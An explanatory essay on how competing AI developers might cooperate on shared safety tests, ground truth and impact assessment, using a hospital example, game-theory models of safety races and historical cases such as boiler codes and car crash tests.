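# Cooperation between competing AI developers on safety standards, ground truth and impact assessment

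## AI safety standards and the companies that would share them

AI safety standards are agreed, written specifications for testing AI systems for danger and reporting the results. Most current debate about them concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the few developers (companies or groups that train AI models) able to build them. These developers compete for the same customers, and each tests its own models in its own way. Lehane (2026) concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, a policy statement from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing risk. Outsiders can therefore rarely compare one developer's safety results with another's. If developers cooperated on standards, they would agree on how to compare safety results while still competing over everything else.

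Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer patients' questions about their medicines at night, and has offers from two developers. Developer A reports that its model gave safe answers to 98 per cent of the questions in its safety test, and Developer B reports 94 per cent. Both describe their models as safe. These percentages barely help the hospital's pharmacists judge which model is safer, because the developers wrote different questions, judged the answers by different rules and ran the models under different conditions. Developer B's model may well be safer despite its lower score.

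### The terms, applied to the hospital

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It might test whether a model can work out a child's dose from body weight, or whether it sends a patient with chest pain to the emergency department instead of continuing to discuss antacids. The word "safe" also covers more than one kind of evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that the large developers support. Its page *Advancing frontier AI safety and security* describes "frontier capability assessments", which look for abilities that could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, but a model that passes all of them could still give bad advice about blood thinners.

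A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant for use on many systems. The hospital has no benchmark result, only scores from each developer's private test. Suppose the two models are equally good, and each answers 99 per cent of routine questions safely and 89 per cent of hard ones, such as questions about several drugs at once. Nine-tenths of Developer A's questions are routine, so its model scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 89 = 98. Half of Developer B's questions are routine and half are hard, so its model scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 89 = 94. The four-point gap comes entirely from the choice of questions, and Developer B's model scores lower because its test is harder.

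Running the same questions on both models would close that gap but leave others. Developer A might let its model consult a drug database during the test while Developer B does not, or count the best of three attempts at each question. The software around a model during a test, including its instructions, tools and number of attempts, is called the harness, and changing it can change the score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what the report of a frontier test increasingly needs to disclose: the system tested, its tools and harness, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks testers made on their own results.

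If developers agreed on such a list and wrote it down, they would have a standard, which is a documented specification of how to do, measure or report something. Standards can be voluntary or legally binding. A useful standard for the hospital might require a particular set of questions, no database, one attempt at each question, and separate scores for routine and hard items. It need not include a pass mark. In everyday speech, a "high standard" means a level of quality, which causes much confusion because two companies can adopt the same measurement standard and get very different results on it.

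Ground truth means the answers or labels that testers treat as correct. For example, a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask a model whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the model replies that the patient should check with a pharmacist first. Developer A's annotators, who label the responses, might mark this reply as safe because a patient who follows the advice comes to no harm. Developer B's annotators might mark it as unsafe because it doesn't mention the bleeding risk and a patient in pain at two in the morning may not call anyone. If one reply in twenty is like this, the two groups' scores for the same replies would differ by five percentage points. Better testing software would not resolve the difference, because the annotators disagree about medicine and about what an adviser owes a patient at night.

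Even a perfectly accurate safety score doesn't measure how a model affects patients. An impact assessment is a structured estimate of how a system affects people, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose both models give unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time, patients send 10,000 questions a month, and one patient in ten acts on an unsafe answer. The result is 200 unsafe answers and 20 harmful mistakes a month. If the patients would otherwise have searched the web and made 30 harmful mistakes, the model prevents ten a month. If the hospital already has a pharmacist on the telephone all night, and patients would have made only five harmful mistakes, the same model adds 15.

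Conformity assessment means checking, often by an outside body, that a product or process meets a standard. The Appia Foundation, a new industry project that OpenAI helped to found, is meant to make this easier. An assessor might rerun the medication test on Developer B's model and confirm that the company followed the procedure and reported the true result. The hospital could then trust the result, but it would still have to ask whether the standard covers the right dangers, since meeting a weak standard is little evidence of safety.

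### What rivals could hold in common

Developers could share a way of measuring, a set of correct answers, or a method for comparing effects, each without the others. With a shared way of measuring, Developers A and B would use the same questions, test harness and report format. Shared correct answers would commit them to the same ruling on the warfarin reply and on each of the thousands of cases like it. With a shared method for comparing effects, they would count the same kinds of harm over the same period and use the same baseline for what patients do when no model is available.

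Most of what the companies have publicly offered concerns measurement. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement that launched the four-developer Forum in July 2023, promised a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Incident reports bear on effects, since they record harm or near-harm outside testing. But a count of incidents includes no comparison, so the hospital could not learn from it whether its patients would be better off with the model or with the telephone.

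Competing AI developers already share some technical formats, so rivalry alone does not prevent common specifications. OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft and others, to maintain open technical formats. One of these is AGENTS.md, a file format for giving instructions to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). However, a common safety test would rank companies' products and could make some look bad, which a shared file format does not do.

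### Common tests and agreements to slow down

Sharing a safety standard doesn't oblige companies to build more slowly. If Developers A and B adopted the same medication test, both could go on training larger models as fast as their money allowed. The test would govern only how they examine what they have built, while an agreement to slow down would restrict what they build or when they build it.

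People often confuse common safety standards with limits on the pace of AI progress, and the companies' leaders have encouraged this by putting both in the same sentence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes as one step of a plan that developers in democratic countries agree on both common safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Lehane asks for "shared standards, including regarding when development should slow or stop". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, applies the phrase "shared AI safety standards" to a proposal that would limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. A reader who supports common tests could easily think these documents ask for nothing more, and an opponent of any slowdown could reject common tests for no good reason.

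*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. It lists testing and auditing as a separate item from pacing in general and from "speed limits" on AI systems that improve themselves. Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing development as both infeasible and undesirable, so the pacing he wants falls well short of a halt.

Anthropic's recent decisions are an example of slowing down without a common measurement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Those steps may make the next model safer, but they don't give the hospital a new way to compare it with a competitor's model.

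An agreement on the pace of AI development would depend on shared measurement standards. Rivals who promise to stop training once a model has some dangerous ability must measure that ability in the same way, or each will conclude that its own model has not reached the threshold. Companies can still share measurement standards without agreeing on pace. There is also a legal reason to keep the two separate, since Amodei's first essay describes some forms of coordination on pace as "legally challenging" and in need of government support.

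### Who would have to agree

The large closed-model developers, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell access to their models but keep private the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Open-weight developers, such as Mistral in France, publish their weights so that anyone can run, test or alter the model. A safety result for the original may not hold for an altered copy. Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, make many of the strongest open-weight models and work under a different government, which complicates any standard written in Washington or London. Lehane argues that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier, and wants safety requirements to apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems. Those requirements would then not cover many of the models a hospital might choose.

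Government testers examine models from competing companies, often before release. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says its work with both has led to concrete improvements in its systems. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, do similar work outside government. In his first essay, Amodei proposes giving these evaluators access similar to an employee's at each frontier developer, like the access some bank supervisors have at banks. Formal standards bodies write the standards that assessors later check against. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint subcommittee on AI, known as SC 42, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leads a consortium on AI. Hospitals and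 patients, who would rely on the results, don't belong to any of these groups.

### From July 2023 to December 2026

The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with four members: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July 2026 that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed common standards for advanced models with world leaders at a Group of Seven summit in France. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, it had still not published the text in September, so outside researchers could not know what the tests were.

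In September, the companies themselves made proposals. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed the three-way effort. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they hoped to launch the body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027 and without government oversight. Not everyone welcomed developers writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Lehane had said a week earlier that industry standards should complement mandatory safeguards, not replace them.

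At the end of that month six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. No Chinese developer signed. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, noted that no means of enforcement had been announced. In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the French president's Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it for lacking enforcement power. In early December several of the same companies accepted the Dumfries House Principles, drawn up after a meeting with King Charles III. The principles include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", quoted by LaCasse in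 *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. To turn that promise into a standard, somebody would have to specify what counts as an honest answer and how to test a model for honesty.

On 3 December the White House published dates for the September accord, which it had agreed with the companies through its Super Intelligence Force. (The name follows an order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government use, described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).) By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026)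 adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company sets its own January standards, and none of the dated commitments is a test that all six would run.

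## Why competitors might cooperate on safety, and why they might not

Every company that signed the September accord could sincerely want all developers to test carefully and still have a reason to test less carefully itself. Careful testing costs money and delays a release, while much of the benefit goes to the public and to competitors. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each member expects to do better by not cooperating. A common test could change these incentives, depending on how accurate it is and what else it reveals about the companies that take it.

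### A game between two developers

Suppose Developers A and B are each about to release a new model. Each can be careful, testing thoroughly and fixing the problems the tests find, or skimp and release sooner. The payoffs in this table are invented. They stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and not hurting anyone, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B skimps |
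|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A skimps** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 for being careful and 8 for skimping, because skimping lets A reach customers first. If B skimps, A gets 1 for being careful and 3 for skimping. A therefore gains 2 by skimping whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both skimp and get 3 each, although both would have got 6 by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, since each developer would gain 2 by breaking it.

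Executives have described a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and use a model to try to explain the exchange. Hassabis and Amodei were talking about the pace of development, but a promise to test carefully is just as easy to break.

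A public test that both models must take changes these payoffs. A developer that fails loses 3, because hospitals and other buyers hear about the failure and go elsewhere. If the test is never wrong, skimping against a careful rival yields 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the 6 for care. Skimping against a rival that also skimps yields 3 − 3 = 0, which is less than 1. Care is now the better choice whatever the other developer does, so both take care and get 6. They do so because buyers can see who skimped and act on it, not because either company has become more public-spirited. Scores from separate private tests would not show buyers who skimped.

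### When the test makes mistakes

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Let *d* be the probability that the test catches a developer that skimped, and *f* the probability that it wrongly fails a careful one. If B is careful, A can now expect 6 − 3*f* from care and 8 − 3*d* from skimping. Care pays when

6 − 3*f* > 8 − 3*d*, or equivalently 3(*d* − *f*) > 2.

If B skimps, A compares 1 − 3*f* for taking care with 3 − 3*d* for skimping, which gives the same condition: 3(*d* − *f*) must exceed 2, so *d* − *f* must be greater than two-thirds. A test that catches 90 per cent of skimpers and wrongly fails 10 per cent of careful developers meets this condition, since 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. If the rates are 80 and 20 per cent, 3 × 0.6 is only 1.8, and both developers would go back to skimping, even though the test is still right four times out of five and buyers would learn something from it.

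Developers have less incentive to be careful when a test misses skimping. Wrongful failures weaken the incentive just as much, because a developer that may well fail anyway has less to gain from being careful. Similarly, the standard theory in the economics of crime predicts that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) explain. In their two experiments, where participants could steal from each other, wrongful convictions weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did. If developers react as those participants did, the condition above overstates how well tests with many false alarms encourage care.

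In the medication test, Developer B can skimp and still pass if it trains its model on leaked test questions, which lowers *d*. If the annotators can't agree about the warfarin reply, a careful developer may fail on questions that its model answered sensibly, which raises *f*. Testers can estimate these rates only by checking the test results against better evidence about the same models.

A heavier penalty can make up for a less accurate test, up to a point. If the penalty for failing is *L* instead of 3, the condition becomes *L*(*d* − *f*) > 2, so a test with a gap of 0.5 between *d* and *f* needs a penalty above 4. If the test fails careful and careless developers equally often, no penalty makes care worthwhile. Heavy penalties can also deter developers from taking part, because careful developers are sometimes penalized too. With a poor test, where *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.45, and a penalty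 of 20, care still beats skimping, since 20 × 0.15 = 3, which is more than 2. But a careful developer expects to lose 20 × 0.45 = 9, which leaves it with −3, compared with 3 if there were no test, so both developers would refuse to take part.

### Five things that make cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse the general form of this game. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. A company cooperates, in their sense, if it keeps up some acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. With the invented payoffs, A should be careful when

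6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*).

This is never true, because the right-hand side is always larger by 2. The comparison contains five quantities: *p* and the four payoffs. Askell and her co-authors identify five factors, each of which changes one of these quantities.

**High trust** raises *p*. In the original game this makes no difference, since A would skimp even if it were certain that B would be careful. Trust starts to matter once A's best response to a careful B is to be careful too. Suppose buyers leave a developer that fails the test only if the other developer has passed, because otherwise they have nowhere better to go. A developer that skimps against a careful rival then gets 5, but if both skimp they still get 3 each. A now does best by doing whatever B does, so it should be careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Shared measurement helps because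 A can look up B's record on a test A understands, which is better evidence than B's press releases.

**Shared upside** raises the payoff of 6 that each developer gets when both are careful. Common tests could do this by saving each company the cost of inventing its own and by attracting cautious customers, such as hospitals, that would buy a model only if they could check its safety.

**Low exposure** raises the payoff of 1 that a careful developer gets when its rival skimps. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, gives the example of lead solder. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using it before they could sell in the European Union, so a company that switched had little to fear from one that didn't. Measurement lowers exposure most when buyers or governments require a test result for entry to a market. A hospital could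 do this on a small scale by refusing bids without one.

**Low advantage** lowers the 8 that a developer gets by skimping while its rival is careful. The summary gives the example of the USB connector, where a manufacturer that departs from the standard ends up with a plug that doesn't fit most devices. Safety standards lack this automatic penalty. A model that fails the medication test will run on the hospital's computers just as well as one that passes, so somebody has to act on the result. Askell and her co-authors think this may be why the nuclear industry's self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

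**Shared downside** lowers the payoff of 3 that each developer gets when both skimp. American nuclear operators founded their institute after the accident at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry. Common tests could persuade developers that a danger threatens all of them. But shared danger alone has a limited effect. If the 3 fell to 0, A would be careful when B skimped, since 1 is better than 0, but would still skimp when B was careful, since 8 is better than 6. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if the first to reach artificial general intelligence gains enough, competitors will race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

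### Repeated rounds

Developers release models repeatedly, so skimping on one release can hurt them later, even without pressure from buyers. Suppose A and B are both careful until one of them skimps, after which both skimp forever. Suppose also that nobody takes the test and that each release has some probability of being followed by another. With the original payoffs, a developer that skimps gains 2 once and then loses 3 on every later release. Being careful is at least as good as skimping if the probability of another release is at least 0.4.

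That assumes each developer discovers at once what the other did. If discovery takes one release longer, the skimper collects 8 twice, and the probability of another round has to be at least about 0.63 for cooperation to hold. So measurement can support cooperation just by showing sooner who has stopped cooperating. Askell and colleagues admit that their model leaves this problem out, because it assumes each company perfectly understands what the other has done. They also warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single round, with little chance to punish anyone later.

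Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to their rival's choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 participants, the most robust predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often.

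The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and their participants weren't running companies, so the result is tentative. It suggests that publishing a developer's safety results could lead competitors to follow its example, whether it is being careful or skimping on safety.

### Who pays for the test, and whose test it is

Someone has to build the common test before it can do any of this. Suppose five developers would each gain 3 from having one, and building it costs 10. If all five split the cost, each pays 2 and comes out ahead by 1. But a developer that declines to pay saves its 2 and still gains 3, provided the other four go ahead at 2.5 each. If two decline, the remaining three would have to pay 3.33 each for something worth 3 to them, so nobody builds the test. The usual remedies for this free-rider problem are compulsory dues, public funding, and shutting out developers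 that don't contribute. Shutting developers out would defeat the purpose of a safety test, because the hospital wants results for every model it might buy.

Developers can free-ride on each other's restraint as well as on each other's money. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that both want to stop a dangerous race, but each prefers to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Companies could treat a demanding safety test the same way: each may be willing to take it and publish the result once another company has gone first.

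Developers that want a common test and will pay for it may still disagree about which one to use. Suppose Developer A's model answers 99.5 per cent of routine medicine questions safely and 85 per cent of hard ones, while Developer B's manages 98 and 92 per cent. On A's test, where nine-tenths of the questions are routine, A's model scores higher, with 98.05 per cent to 97.4. On B's test, where half are routine, B's model scores higher, with 95 per cent to 92.25. Each developer has a commercial reason to propose its own test and can defend it with a respectable argument about what patients really ask.

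The payoffs for this dispute might be 5 to the developer whose test becomes the standard, 3 to the other, and 1 each if they fail to agree. Unlike a promise to be careful, a settlement here needs no outside enforcement, because once everyone uses A's test, B would only fall from 3 to 1 by going back to its own. Reaching a settlement is harder, since each side can gain by holding out for the other to give in. Sometimes a better-designed standard removes most of the conflict. If it requires separate scores for routine and hard questions, the hospital can see both developers' strengths and decide which matters more to it.

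Bargaining also lets developers weaken the test. They may be able to agree quickly on one that nobody fails, so *d* and *f* are both zero and nobody's behaviour changes. Critics of industry-written standards have good reason to worry about this, but supporters can reply that developers who expect to earn 6 instead of 3 want a test that works. Both could be right, because a developer that knows it is behind on safety will want a weak test even if the leaders don't.

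### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

More information can also reduce safety, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

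In this model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins. The parameter *µ* sets how much skill matters. When it is large, skill decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

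If two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2 don't know either team's capability, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning too little to justify the danger. Both teams choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team can see how much safety it would have to give up to overtake the leader, so the leader cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk. The leader's safety level is then *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the size of its lead, or complete safety if the lead is larger than *e*. A team that is ahead by 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.3, and its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

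The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is hard to maintain in 2026, when developers sell their models and compare them on public benchmarks. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, where publishing capabilities raises the risk in the first row, makes almost no difference in the second and lowers it in the third.

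*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds two opposing effects when states learn about each other's capabilities. Rivals that find they are far apart in capability compete less, while close rivals have more reason to take risks. Today's leading developers may be close enough for the second effect to matter.

### What the model assumes

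Several assumptions in *Racing to the Precipice* may exaggerate the danger of information. The race has one finish line, and each team chooses a safety level that it can't later change in response to the others. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, so it hits all of them equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. Most importantly, the teams can't make agreements and nobody penalises a low safety level. If an outside body could force every team to choose *s* = 1, the most capable team would win and the risk would be zero, however much the teams knew about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves suggested that friendlier teams might agree to avoid the race to the bottom, and noted that secrecy could get in the way of the necessary trust.

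The result can reverse when companies can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. As the leading firm gets further ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can hold each other to a safe pace even when each firm's newest models are secret. In between, they can keep to a safe pace only if each firm learns of the other's internal progress quickly enough.

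A firm can use a delay to build a lead. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development, and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains three months of full-speed development before its rival can react. The economists suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's, could shorten the delay.

In *Racing to Ruin*, more transparency is not always better. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. When the firms only half trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, though a larger improvement restores it.

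### Whether safety results carry the same danger

These models are about capability, but a safety standard would, at least in principle, have developers share safety results instead. Whether the warning still applies depends on how much those results reveal about capability.

In Armstrong's model, publishing a safety level could reveal a team's exact capability. When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams choose higher safety levels. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team that published a safety level of 0.6 would also tell its rival that its capability was 1.2. If both teams published their levels and could still change their plans, they would be in the same position as teams whose capabilities are public. Reporting only whether a team meets a common pass mark reveals less than a detailed score, because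 it doesn't distinguish between the teams that pass.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines whether safety warnings can speed up competitors. It opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned from the announcement that they had work to do, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

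In the model, a developer finds proof that its AI has a dangerous ability and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning contains no capability scores, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor treats it as a sign that the developer may be ahead. The confirmed danger makes rushing less attractive to the competitor, but the sign that it may be behind makes catching up more valuable. If the second effect is stronger, the competitor sometimes speeds up. Developers with a valuable lead have the most to lose if competitors try to catch up, so they stay silent more often.

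Ding gives a numerical example with invented values. Among developers that find a danger, 18 per cent of the advanced ones and 28 per cent of the others publish it, and the competitor speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly, because defenders act on them. If a larger reward persuades more developers to publish, the competitor speeds up every time and the warnings make an accident more likely. If developers can also warn defenders confidentially, the competitor speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large as in the first case.

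A standard could go further and require developers to publish every dangerous finding. This would end the selective silence, but in Ding's model it would also make each finding a stronger sign of progress, so the competitor would always speed up in response. With the same invented values, compulsory publication raises the probability of an accident by 0.2 percentage points. Sending every finding to defenders in confidence lowers it by 0.6 points, if nothing leaks and defenders can use the findings as well as they could if they were published. The sizes of these effects mean little because the values are invented, but their opposite directions are a good argument against treating all safety results alike.

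Developer B would learn very little from the medication test about how close Developer A was to its next breakthrough. This is probably true of most tests of whether a model gives harmful advice or refuses dangerous requests, so developers could publish those results without much fear of speeding up a race. But tests for the ability to build weapons or break into computers measure capability directly, so the worry in *Racing to the Precipice* applies to them almost unchanged.

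The two recent lines of work have conflicting implications for those tests. Fudenberg and Koh want competitors to learn about each other's internal progress quickly, so that neither can race in secret, while Ding's results support telling defenders but not competitors. An independent evaluator might partly achieve both aims by confirming to everyone that a developer has stayed below an agreed limit, without saying how far below. The evaluator would need access to the developer's secrets, and competition law would restrict what it could tell rivals.

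## What shared standards did for boilers, cars and aircraft

Game theory can show how a common test might make developers more careful, but not how often such tests have improved safety. Broad economic studies of standards mostly measure trade and productivity, so the evidence on safety has to come from particular machines that used to kill many people. Steam boilers, cars and airliners all became much safer after the introduction of common ways to measure or prevent their failures. These cases are a biased sample because they are famous successes, and other changes were making each machine safer at the same time.

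### Steam boilers

In the United States, 170 steam boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to an insurer's records published the following March in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives 159 explosions for the same year. Consistent inspections and operating guidelines barely existed. By its own account, ASME was founded in 1880 mainly so that engineers could exchange technical information and meet each other, though a popular story says they founded it to stop the explosions.

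Binding rules came only after further disasters. In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Operators at the time regularly turned up the pressure, according to J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015). Massachusetts had boiler rules in law by 1908, although some companies had argued that the government should not interfere in a private matter and others, as Design World recounts, had opposed any limit on steam pressure. In May 1910 three boilers exploded together at a tin-plate works in Canton, Ohio, killing between 15 and 17 people, according to Farm Collector. Ohio adopted its own rules the next year.

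Manufacturers now had a commercial reason to want a single code, since a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. ASME dates the idea for its code to 1911, and volunteer engineers wrote the code. According to Invention & Technology, the first edition (1914–15) was the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers. States and cities then gave it legal force by adopting it.

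The code let an inspector calculate how much pressure a boiler could safely hold. For a cylindrical shell, the rule was

*P* = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*),

where *P* is the highest permitted pressure, *S* the strength of the steel, *t* its thickness, *E* the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the plate's, *R* the radius of the shell and *F* a safety factor of 5. Take half-inch steel that breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80 per cent as strong as the plate, and a radius of 30 inches. The permitted pressure is 22,000 / 150, or about 147 pounds per square inch, and the shell should burst only at about five times that. Two inspectors who measure the same boiler will get the same answer, whoever built it.

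Boiler and pressure-vessel accidents in North America killed 127 people in the ten years to 2001, according to ACHR News, a trade publication. That is fewer than 13 a year, about 95 per cent below the American figure for 1880, even though the population had grown more than fivefold and the later count covers more territory and more kinds of vessel. Incident figures are not comparable in the same way. *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997), from the National Board, the inspectors' association, reports 2,087 incidents in 1996, but that total includes failures that never came near an explosion, while the 1880 figure of 170 counts only explosions.

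The code accounts for some unknown share of the fall in deaths. Over the same century, steel improved, electric motors replaced steam engines in factories, and insurers inspected the boilers they covered. American steamboats were already getting safer per mile travelled before federal regulation took effect. Comparing 1880 with the 1990s can't isolate the code's contribution. A better test would compare states that adopted it early with states that adopted it late, allowing for how many boilers each had.

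The code also depends on people to follow it and to check that it is followed. The leading causes of incidents in the 1990s were low water, operator error and poor maintenance, none of which a design rule can fix. In 2017 a corroded pressure vessel exploded at a box company in St. Louis, killing four people. *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), from federal investigators at the CSB, lists inspection and regulation among the key issues.

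### Car crash tests

Carmakers got a common safety test without having to agree to one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor for each. In its moderate overlap test, which began in 1995, 40 per cent of the car's width hits a crushable barrier at 40 miles an hour. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Instruments record the forces on its body, and greasepaint on its head and legs marks whatever it strikes.

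The dummy, speed and barrier are always the same, so a difference between two results comes from the cars. But a heavy car hits the barrier with more energy than a light one, so the institute tells buyers to compare frontal ratings only between cars of similar weight. It also warns that a person of another size or in another position could be injured in a crash where the dummy narrowly avoids injury.

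Using 14 years of crash data, IIHS found that drivers of cars rated good in its moderate overlap test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. By 2012 nearly every new car was rated good, so the test could no longer help buyers choose. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, many of which involved only the outer edge of the car. So IIHS added a small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier.

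Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, checked the newer test against police-reported crashes. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of cars rated good were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 per cent for cars rated acceptable and 5 per cent for cars rated marginal, though the 5 per cent difference was too small to rule out chance.

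Safer drivers may also buy safer cars. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* attributes some of the difference between models to how people drive them. Teoh and Monfort counted deaths per crash instead of per car, so differences in mileage don't distort their result, but unusually fast driving still might. The institute's own staff did this research, which is another reason for some caution.

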